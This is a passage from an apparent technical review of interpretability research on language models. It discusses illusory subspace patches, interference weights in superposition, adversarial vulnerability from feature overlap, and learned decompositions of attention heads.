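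Now (1, 1, 0) carries $x$ to the output, the second direction is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third unit is a mixture of the last two directions. Whether a direction counts as illusory therefore depends on which parts of a network we treat as separate units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend their choice of units on the grounds that heads and MLPs usually seem to do different kinds of work. That seems reasonable for the MLP in the IOI experiment, but an arbitrary division of a single layer would be harder to defend.

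Wu and colleagues also argue that the experimental evidence is weak. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since a DAS study of another model reached about 85%. They add that a 50% drop in preference can mean very little. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers this to 0.5025, the model still answers correctly even though its preference has halved.

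The IOI experiment was not close to such a tie. The average gap between the two names' scores was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing the gap by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a large change for one component, even if it rarely flips the answer.

The reply's own experiments also suggest that low interchange accuracy can't rule out a role in the computation. In layer 8, a direction in the combined output of the attention heads reached about 48%, but directions in single heads reached 0%. The S-inhibition head (8,6) scored 0% alone and less than 20% together with (8,10), although removing either head from the full set lowered accuracy more than removing any other. When a signal is spread over several heads, each one can look irrelevant by this measure.

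The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt it would work for other facts. The conference version says the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't explain the IOI result in the same way, because that experiment tested the direction on new sentences. Overfitting also doesn't make a successful patch better evidence of where the model stores a fact.

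### When activations leave their usual range

Every ordinary input to the three-unit network gives a hidden vector of the form $(x, 0, x)$. The patch along (1, 1, 0) produces (2, 1, 1), which no input can produce. This might be a reason to reject any patch that takes activations outside their usual range.

This would also reject the faithful patch. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 3), which is just as impossible, because the first and third units are always equal on ordinary inputs. It is even further from the nearest ordinary vector (1.41 compared with 1.22). Patching combines parts of two activations, so it often produces combinations that never occur naturally.

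A more informative test is whether the patch gives a *readable* part a value it never normally has. In the example, the patch along (1, 1, 0) sets the second unit to 1, although that unit is zero on every ordinary input, while patching the third unit gives it a value it often has. But this comparison again depends on how we divide the network into parts.

More recent work on sparse autoencoders also suggests that a successful edit can show that we can control a behaviour without identifying the units the model uses to produce it. Shi and colleagues report that the nearly random autoencoders mentioned earlier did about as well as fully trained ones on RAVEL too, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. RAVEL tests whether editing an autoencoder's features changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. On a different test, which used the IOI circuit, an autoencoder with frozen random directions did much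 worse than trained ones.

### Checking whether a subspace is in use

Several checks help to distinguish a subspace that the model uses from a dormant one, though each can fail.

1. **Patch only the readable part, rescaled to length one.** If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch probably relied on a disconnected part. This requires a clear boundary between the component and what reads it.
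2. **Patch the whole component.** If a small subspace has a large effect and the whole component has none, the subspace may be dormant. But other parts of the component may have cancelled the effect, or backup heads may have compensated for it.
3. **Look at ordinary inputs.** The readable part should vary with the feature when nobody intervenes, and some component should write that variation. For the learned direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found that only the S-inhibition heads' output along it depended on the order of the names, as the known circuit predicts.
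4. **Find the direction in another way.** The gradient of the name movers' attention scores gave a direction similar to the one from DAS, without using the model's answers.
5. **Repeat the search with random weights.** If it succeeds equally well in a component that has learned nothing, success in the trained component isn't evidence of a learned function.
6. **Test on new inputs.** A direction that works for only one pair of sentences may simply force an answer. But the MLP direction in the IOI experiment passed this check, so generalisation isn't enough.

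Franco and Crovella's interventions on signal slices avoid the main problem. They change only what an earlier head wrote along directions that the later head reads, so no disconnected part can drive the effect. The third check is still needed, because if the earlier head writes the same output on every sentence, removing that output may disrupt the later head's attention even though it carries no information about which name to choose.

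## Which connections between overlapping features does the model rely on?

A patch can activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A connection can also be active on ordinary inputs and change the model's output without improving its predictions. Overlap between features creates many such connections, and they look much like useful ones in the weights.

### Reading a connection from the weights

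Suppose one layer writes feature $j$ along the direction $w_j$, and a unit in a later layer reads the residual stream along $r_i$. The unit could be a neuron, a learned feature or an output token. The connection between the two is

$$U_{ij} = r_i\cdot w_j$$

or $r_i^\top M w_j$ if another weight matrix $M$, such as a head's OV matrix, lies between them. Researchers call $U_{ij}$ a *virtual weight*, because it is a product of the model's weights rather than one of them. If feature $j$ has strength 3, it adds $3U_{ij}$ to the unit's input.

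Suppose a unit has learned to read feature B with strength 5, so its reading direction is five times B's direction. Feature A is irrelevant to the unit's function, but its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with B's. The virtual weight from A to the unit is then 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is called an *interference weight* because the model never learned a connection between the two.

Tilting the reading direction could remove this weight, but not the weights from all the other features at once. If $n$ features of length one spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squares of the unit's virtual weights add up to $\lVert r_i\rVert^2\,n/m$. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, this sum is about 326 for our unit. B's weight of 5 contributes 25, and interference contributes the other 301, so a typical interference weight has a size of about 0.17. That is small compared with 5, but we couldn't use size to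 tell a useful weight of 0.1 from interference.

### Correct features are not enough

In an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this problem *weight superposition*. Even a perfect list of features would not give us a correct circuit, because the connections between features still pass through too few dimensions. They think this may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits for all inputs at once.

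Olah and colleagues first treated the toy model of Elhage and colleagues as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. Its virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$, so the diagonal entries are useful and the off-diagonal entries are interference. They trained two copies with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match between the copies.

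Size alone separates the two kinds of weight in this model. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied earlier, it didn't. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and its useful and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network to compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v)$$

where $A$ is a sparse matrix of connections that the experimenters chose. The network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions, and one can compare its virtual weights with $A$. Useful and interference weights now overlapped in size, but only in a carefully chosen setup, and the resemblance to real models did not last when training continued to convergence.

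The note considers two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the weight the network would learn if it had room for every feature. A weight of 2.3 might then consist of 2 units of useful weight and 0.3 of interference. Under the second definition, the whole weight is interference if deleting it doesn't raise the loss. If deleting it does raise the loss, all 2.3 units count as useful.

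Both definitions take too much computation to use on large models. With ten million features in each of two layers, the second would require 100 trillion separate deletions. Olah and colleagues therefore tried substitutes that take less computation, including the weight's size, how often both features are active together, and the average effect of one feature on the other. These substitutes looked much more promising when useful weights counted in proportion to their effect on the loss than when they all counted equally.

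In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the second toy model but froze the weights that compress the features. They trained a mask to rank the virtual weights by how much the network relies on them, and the mask identified the important ones far better than the substitutes that require less compute.

They also object that deleting one weight at a time misses interactions between weights. Suppose features A and C always occur together at equal strength, and their interference weights to some unit are +1 and −1, so their contributions cancel. Deleting either weight disturbs the unit, so each looks useful, but deleting both changes nothing. A mask can detect this because it removes many weights together. When Arora and colleagues kept only the weights their mask ranked highest, the network's loss could fall below the unaltered network's.

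### "IN" and "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so each output token's score is exactly the sum of three contributions: one from the *direct path*, which runs from the current token and its position straight to the output, one through the attention heads, and one through the MLP.

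The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after the token "IN". None of the three paths gives "E" its highest score. The direct path adds most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but "E" scores fairly high on all three. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Next token | Direct | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
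| "E" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| "ATION" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "ely" | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| " Mrs" | 5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Among these four tokens, "E" would get about 98% of the probability.

The token "IN" has its largest virtual weight to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the weight. Superposition is a plausible cause, because the weights from 4,096 tokens to 4,096 outputs all pass through 256 dimensions, and training can't set each one separately. However, the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have shrunk this weight.

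Turner and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole model by replacing the MLP's neurons with the 4,096 features of a *transcoder*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. They then wrote out every virtual weight between the model's inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), features and outputs. A separate correction term accounts for the transcoder's errors.

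| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output, direct | 21 million |
| Input to output, through the OV matrices | 84 million |
| Input to feature, direct | 21 million |
| Input to feature, through the OV matrices | 84 million |
| Feature to output | 17 million |
| Input to input, through the QK matrices | 105 million |

This adds up to 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the model itself.

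### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each output token's score, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source of strength $s$ to a single output token $j$, it becomes

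$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

A large weight can therefore have little effect if its target is unlikely whenever its source is active. If the source has strength 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 contributes 0.0002 to the average, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 contributes 0.026, about 130 times as much.

A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when we delete it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. If $t$ is the correct next token, the helpfulness of the same kind of weight is

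$$\mathbb E\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\Big]$$

The second term appears only when $j$ is the correct token. "utions" is never correct after "IN", so only the first term remains, and it is negative for any positive weight. Deleting the weight therefore lowers the loss every time. But if $sw$ is 2 and the probability is 0.0001, the loss falls by less than 0.0001, so training pushes only weakly toward removing the weight.

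The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Those top weights all went to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. Effectiveness varied continuously over ten orders of magnitude, with no clear gap between effective and ineffective weights.

Weight size was a better guide for some features than for others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size ranked the Arabic-script weights lower, but some harmful weights were still among the most effective.

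Another feature was active mainly on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but the same positions also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancelled. These large weights therefore overstate how much the feature depends on position. Attention provided evidence that the text was code, and the important direct weights included negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which kept the feature off unless the current token was a line break. A method that looks for features that are active together would probably miss these negative weights, because they keep the feature inactive.

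### How many connections help?

In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the most effective ones were all helpful. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats per token.

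| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

This worked much better than deleting the smallest weights first. But keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged the predictions.

A better measure than effectiveness probably wouldn't reduce the number of weights much further. In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these values were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The most helpful 2.4% of weights provided 90% of the total benefit. Scaled up from the sample, that would still be about 8 million weights. Because weights interact, the model might not work with only those, and nobody has tested whether it does. Together, the harmful weights did about a thirteenth as much harm as the helpful ones did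 good.

So even in this tiny model, removing interference weights leaves millions of connections to explain. Turner and colleagues suspect that the number is so high partly because of the units they chose. For instance, individual tokens may be poor units if the model mostly works with parts of speech or languages. Their transcoder also had some polysemantic features, which could add to the number of connections.

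### Causal but not useful

Whenever the current token is "IN", the "utions" weight raises the score of "utions" by its full value. An experimenter who deleted the weight would find a large drop in that score, a tiny change in the probability of "utions", and a slightly lower loss.

An interference weight pushes its target in the same direction every time its source is active, so it is not noise in the sense of random variation. The noise dimensions of an attention head are different again, because their contributions to a single attention score roughly cancel. In both cases, a connection called "noise" can still have an effect.

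A circuit method that treats any effect of patching as evidence will therefore include an interference weight in the circuit if its effect is large enough. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) instead prioritise connections with strongly positive scores, and use repeated resampling to find connections with consistent scores. This should exclude some harmful connections.

But a connection can score positively on one task without being helpful in general. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so an interference weight may favour the right answer on a narrow set of sentences by chance. Conversely, negative name movers reduce GPT-2 small's preference for the right name in the IOI task, but they may lower the loss on ordinary text if they guard against overconfidence. To find out whether a connection is useful in general, one has to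 measure the loss on data similar to the training data.

Overlap can be useful, as with "Christmas" and "December". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features are correlated, interference between them can reinforce the signal. A connection that comes from overlap but lowers the loss isn't interference by Turner and colleagues' definition, which covers only irrelevant or harmful weights. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) propose a measure that combines how much features overlap with how they are used. It separates constructive from destructive interference, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones.

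Someone who wants to know what training favoured would leave interference weights out of a circuit, but someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on unusual inputs may need them. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights matter less than useful ones for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they are not fully convinced and say the idea needs serious scrutiny.

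### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Interference weights could be why such changes work. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their interference partly cancels, but an attacker can choose many small changes whose effects on the output add up.

Interference could give an attacker much more control over the unit that reads feature B with strength 5. The squares of the unit's virtual weights add up to 326. If an attacker can change all 10,000 feature strengths freely, a total change of length one can shift the unit's input by $\sqrt{326}$, or about 18. Without interference, a change of that length could shift it by only 5. With interference, the attacker could shift it by about 17 without changing B at all. Real attackers have less freedom because they can only change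 pixels or words.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the models easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs made the models more robust and reduced superposition. In an image classifier, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions better, which is weak evidence of less superposition because other changes in the activations might also improve reconstruction.

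The reduction might happen because the network stops representing some features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Models trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features. However, the setup made this likely, because by a rough calculation the attacks were about five times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take.

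*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence. In its toy classifiers, the best attack predicted from the overlaps between features had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the attacks that an optimiser found. This match is expected in a linear network, because the optimiser's gradient depends directly on those overlaps. It is more informative that all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had a dimension for every class.

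Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern when strong weight decay confined their activations to fewer dimensions.

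These experiments concern the directions for output classes, not intermediate features, and none of them deleted individual interference weights to see whether an attack stopped working. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in a network with plenty of dimensions for its features, that may be a weakness other than superposition.

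## Do learned features or weight components describe a head better than singular vectors?

The SVD splits an attention head in GPT-2 small into at most 64 slices, with query directions at right angles to each other. If the head responds to more than 64 features, or to features that overlap, the slices can't give each feature its own direction. In the toy models of Franco and colleagues, training usually moved the important features so that this wasn't a problem, but a head that had too many feature pairs to match put several of them on one slice.

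The SVD also gives each query direction exactly one key direction. Suppose a head attends from the verb "is" to either "it" or "there". Let $q$ be the verb's direction and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the directions of the other two words. If all three have length one, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are at right angles, the QK matrix could be

$$q\,(k_1+k_2)^\top = \sqrt2\;q\left(\frac{k_1+k_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^{\top}$$

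This matrix has a single slice, whose key direction is 45 degrees from the directions of both words. The slice gives the right attention scores, but it doesn't show that the head responds to two different words.

Finally, the slices describe one head at a time, although heads can share a computation. Several methods avoid these restrictions by learning their units from data. Some decompose a layer's output, while others decompose its attention scores, the residual stream or the weights.

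### Features in a layer's output

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to attention by training them on what the heads write. If $e$ is the direction along which the autoencoder reads a feature, the feature's activation at token $t$, before the bias and the ReLU, is

$$\sum_h\sum_s A^h_{ts}\;e\cdot W_O^hW_V^h\,x_s$$

Each term belongs to one head $h$ and one attended token $s$, so we can calculate which heads and tokens activated the feature. One feature can draw on several heads, which a slice can't do. But the formula takes the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$ as given.

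Jermyn and colleagues found that such features were broadly interpretable and included induction features, but could not use them to explain how attention patterns form. Each head's share of a feature also changes from text to text, so a feature has no fixed set of heads. Adding these features to circuits built from MLP features made the circuits somewhat easier to interpret, but less so than the researchers had expected. Many of the attention features resembled features already in the circuit or were easy to guess from it.

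They generally prefer a *multitoken transcoder*, which gives each feature a fixed mixture of heads. Its activation at token $t$ is

$$z_i(t) = \sum_s\Big(\sum_h m_{ih}\,A^h_{ts}\Big) f_i(x_s)$$

where $f_i(x_s)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the attended token and $m_{ih}$ is the learned weight of head $h$. They trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

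Jermyn and colleagues used this design to test for attention superposition in a real language model. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also connected apparently unrelated tokens more often. The restriction would make the transcoder somewhat worse even without attention superposition, so the size of the gap is more informative than the fact that there is one.

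They also found that an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. They take this as significant evidence that attention features span layers. But the shared autoencoder could also need fewer active features if the heads in layer 10 copied some of the same information as those in layer 4, even if the layers shared no computation. They ask readers to treat all the results in the note like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

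### Pairs of query and key features

A multitoken transcoder reuses the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Explaining that requires features of the query token, features of the key token, and a list of which ones interact.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a project from the winter 2023–24 round of the MATS research programme, learned such a list for three layers of GPT-2 small. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would reconstruct the queries and keys themselves, but much of their variation has no effect after softmax. Suppose three tokens have these scores after division by 8:

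| Change | "Mary" | "John" | "store" | Attention on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −3 | −6 | 99.3% |
| Lower "store" by 5 | 2 | −3 | −11 | 99.3% |
| Raise "John" by 5 | 2 | 2 | −6 | 50% |

Both changes have the same squared error, but only the second one matters. An autoencoder that minimises squared error would therefore use some of its features to represent differences among scores that are too low to matter. Those scores still have to stay low, as the third row shows.

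The project instead trained two sets of features, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the model's attention weights. If $a_i(x)$ and $b_j(y)$ are the features' strengths in the two tokens, the score in head $h$ is

$$s_h(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} a_i(x)\,M_{ijh}\,b_j(y)$$

apart from a correction for biases. $M_{ijh}$ is the dot product of what the two features contribute to the head's query and key.

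A large entry of $M$ doesn't always indicate a useful connection. If two features never occur in the same text, they can overlap without hurting the model's performance. A tiny language model similarly connected "IN" to "utions". The project therefore trained a mask that removed as many entries as possible while preserving the attention weights.

With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, $M$ has about 69 million entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them and kept between 25,000 and 51,000. That percentage overstates the mask's success, because most features had stopped activating during training. Among pairs of features that still activated, the mask removed 80 to 90%.

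| Features still live | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the query side | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| On the key side | 524 | 256 | 466 |

The 12 heads of a layer have 768 slices in total, so the layer used fewer live features than it has slices. But the heads share these features, so any one head may use more of them than its 64 slices could represent separately. The numbers are also uncertain, because the project didn't use the standard technique for reviving dead features and, by its own account, its training was probably far from optimal.

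Some of the pairs help to explain the IOI circuit. For the name mover (10,0) and the negative name mover (10,7), the most active pair had the same key feature, which responded to names. These two heads seem to attend to names for the same reason, but copy them with opposite effects. One query feature responded to titles that usually precede a name. The project suggests that name movers may look redundant because they each attend to names for different reasons. Another query feature, which was active on a large share of tokens, made heads attend to the token that marks the beginning of the text, so it may switch the heads off. Many other features and pairs were hard to interpret.

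Jermyn and colleagues tried a simpler arrangement, which they call *QK diagonalization*. Query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,b_i(y)$$

This resembles a sum over slices, except that there can be more than 64 pairs and their directions can overlap. But it didn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately unless the number of active features approached the number of dimensions in the head. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, and adding more did not help. When several heads shared the features, half of the remaining features raised attention scores and the other half lowered them by about the same amount.

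They suspect that one dimension per pair is too few and have moved on to pairs with several dimensions. He and colleagues had the same problem with Lorsa. Before QK diagonalization, Jermyn and colleagues had also tried to imitate an attention layer with a wider layer of simple heads. Some of those heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the training problems were hard to solve.

### Splitting the stream into independent subspaces

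In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) look for groups of features instead of single ones. They argue that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. A model can let such features overlap without much loss, while keeping different groups at right angles to each other. Each group would then have its own subspace, which works like a variable with many possible values.

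To find these subspaces, they use the distances between activations. Suppose one group has three directions in the $xy$ plane and another has two opposite directions along the $z$ axis, and every activation combines one feature from each group. In the $xy$ plane, all activations lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. In the $xz$ plane, they spread over the whole plane, and neighbours are further apart. The method rotates the space and splits it into subspaces so as to minimise

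$$\frac1N\sum_s\sum_n \lVert P_s h_n - P_s h_{n^*}\rVert$$

Here $P_s$ projects onto subspace $s$, and $h_{n^*}$ is the nearest other activation to $h_n$ within that subspace. The method starts with small subspaces and merges any two that remain strongly dependent. Unlike distributed alignment search, it needs no labels and never uses the model's answers while learning the rotation.

In a toy model with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features, the method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. In larger toy models, it sometimes ended with an imperfect split.

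Huang and Hahn then split the residual stream of GPT-2 small into subspaces and tested them on known circuits. Four tests concerned information in the IOI circuit, such as the position of the repeated name. The fifth used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should predict a number above 32. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has the whole effect.

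In the year test, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of correct years by about 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5 points, and the other 11 subspaces had effects below 2 points. Across all five tests, the average coefficient was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering autoencoder features and 0.21 for random subspaces.

The advantage over autoencoder features may be smaller than it appears. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on these tests. The averages also include versions of the coefficient that adjust for each subspace's size and variance. Without those adjustments, the clustered features did better on two of the five tests, those for the position and identity of the repeated name in layer 8.

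The method also works to some extent on larger models. Given "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and then "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in", a model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching one 256-dimensional subspace from a text about an invented person made the model always copy. When the invented name replaced only the first mention of Planck, which should disrupt copying, patching the same subspace made no difference. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. The circuits behind these answers are unknown, so this evidence is less conclusive than the GPT-2 tests.

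Huang and Hahn propose using an attention head's weights to work out which subspaces it reads from and writes to, but this would not describe what the head does. The resulting circuit would not depend on the input, but it would be coarse, because their smallest subspaces in language models have 32 dimensions.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that methods of this kind may find the wrong units. Activations reflect regularities in the data, including ones the model never uses. If a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, its activations will contain that curve even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore distinguish features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which its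 later computations use.

In one of their examples, a model represents coloured shapes on two axes, with blue as +1 and red as −1 on one, and square as +1 and circle as −1 on the other. A sparse autoencoder can describe each object with one active feature if it learns "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle". If it learns separate features for colour and shape, it needs two active features per object. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the four combinations, even if later layers read colour and shape independently.

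Now suppose an attention head reads only colour. All four learned features will seem to be connected to the head, but its only slice lies along the colour axis. The singular vectors describe this head better because they come from the weights it reads with.

Another example is a layer that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. The next layer reads one direction of the ten-dimensional activation, but the other nine also vary with $x$, and nothing in the activations shows which one it reads. A commenter found that direction from gradients, but gradients also depend on the weights, so this supports the argument that activations alone are not enough. Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* and says that a model's features need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations.

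Some commenters replied that researchers can test a candidate feature by changing it and watching the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this gives some evidence, but a direction close to a true feature could also pass. Such tests also come after the search for features, so they can reject bad units but can't find better ones. Another commenter thought "red square" a useful feature even if the model stores colour and shape separately. That seems right if we only want to know what information is present, but describing a circuit in the wrong units turns one connection into four.

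Another objection is that weights alone can't tell us what a feature means, since the same weights could be safe on one kind of data and unsafe on another. This is a good reason to use activations as well as weights, and Chughtai and Bushnaq object only to decomposing a layer's activations in isolation. They also concede that they have no conclusive argument, which is why their title says "may be". Sparse autoencoders don't always learn combinations of features. If three features from each of two sets are active at once, there are nine active combinations but only six active separate features, so the sparsity penalty favours learning the separate features. But the model may not use the sparser description.

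The argument applies most directly to autoencoders on attention outputs and to the subspace method. If two properties nearly always occur together, such as a text's language and its alphabet, the subspace method will tend to merge them, even if different heads read them. The argument applies less to query and key features trained to reproduce attention weights, or to ACC++, which combines a head's weights with its inputs.

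### Decomposing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a method that decomposes the weights while taking their effect on the model's output into account. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a *subcomponent*, which reads one direction and writes one direction, like a slice. But the directions of different subcomponents needn't be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

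A separate network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* $g_c$ at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). To test these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and measures how much the model's predictions change. Some of these numbers are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the most damaging combination. A penalty keeps the importances low, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary.

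A subcomponent therefore counts as unimportant only if we can remove it fully or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones, without changing the model's predictions. This is much stricter than the definition of a head's noise dimensions. In the six-slice example, deleting all four noise slices changed the score by 0.2, but deleting only the two negative ones would raise it by 4.2. If that changed the model's predictions, the four would not all count as unimportant under this method.

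The experimenters decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. They then measured how well the subcomponents predict text:

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 |
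| Only subcomponents with nonzero importance | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the necessary subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

The adversarial test shows a larger weakness. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, but 40 after 320 steps, so removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents can completely change the output. Perfect robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because an adversary can add up the small effects of interference in parts of the model that are otherwise inactive. The paper leaves open how much robustness is enough.

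There is better evidence that the number of subcomponents reflects the model rather than the settings. When the experimenters varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features as they got larger. With standard training, the subcomponents reproduced the MLPs better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective. The comparison did not cover attention.

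### A query that matters only with the right key

For attention, we can write a head's score as a sum over every pair of a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $d$:

$$\sum_{c,d}(v_c\cdot x)\,(u_c^h\cdot R\,u_d^h)\,(v_d\cdot y)$$

Here $u_c^h$ is the part of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. A query subcomponent can interact with several key subcomponents and contribute to several heads, unlike a slice's query direction.

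The six heads of layer 1 have 768 query dimensions in total, but only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents remained in use. Layer 1 has the fewest subcomponents of any layer, so the other layers may be harder to describe.

Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It responds strongly to most of them, but it is usually causally important only after words such as "it", "there" or "here". In "Senator Ensign was living", it responds strongly to "was" but is not causally important. This is because each pair of query and key subcomponents adds the product of its query factor, interaction and key factor to the score. If the query factor is 4, the interaction is 2 and the key factor is 3, the pair adds 24. If no earlier token activates the right key subcomponent, the key factor is close to zero, so the pair adds almost nothing.

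Two key subcomponents interact strongly with it. One responds to "it", and the other responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The SVD of a head could combine them into a single key direction, as in the example at the start of this section. The match doesn't always follow grammar, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

This example also shows why a strong activation is poor evidence that a model is using a feature. Someone who looked only at the query token would think subcomponent 308 was active in both kinds of sentence.

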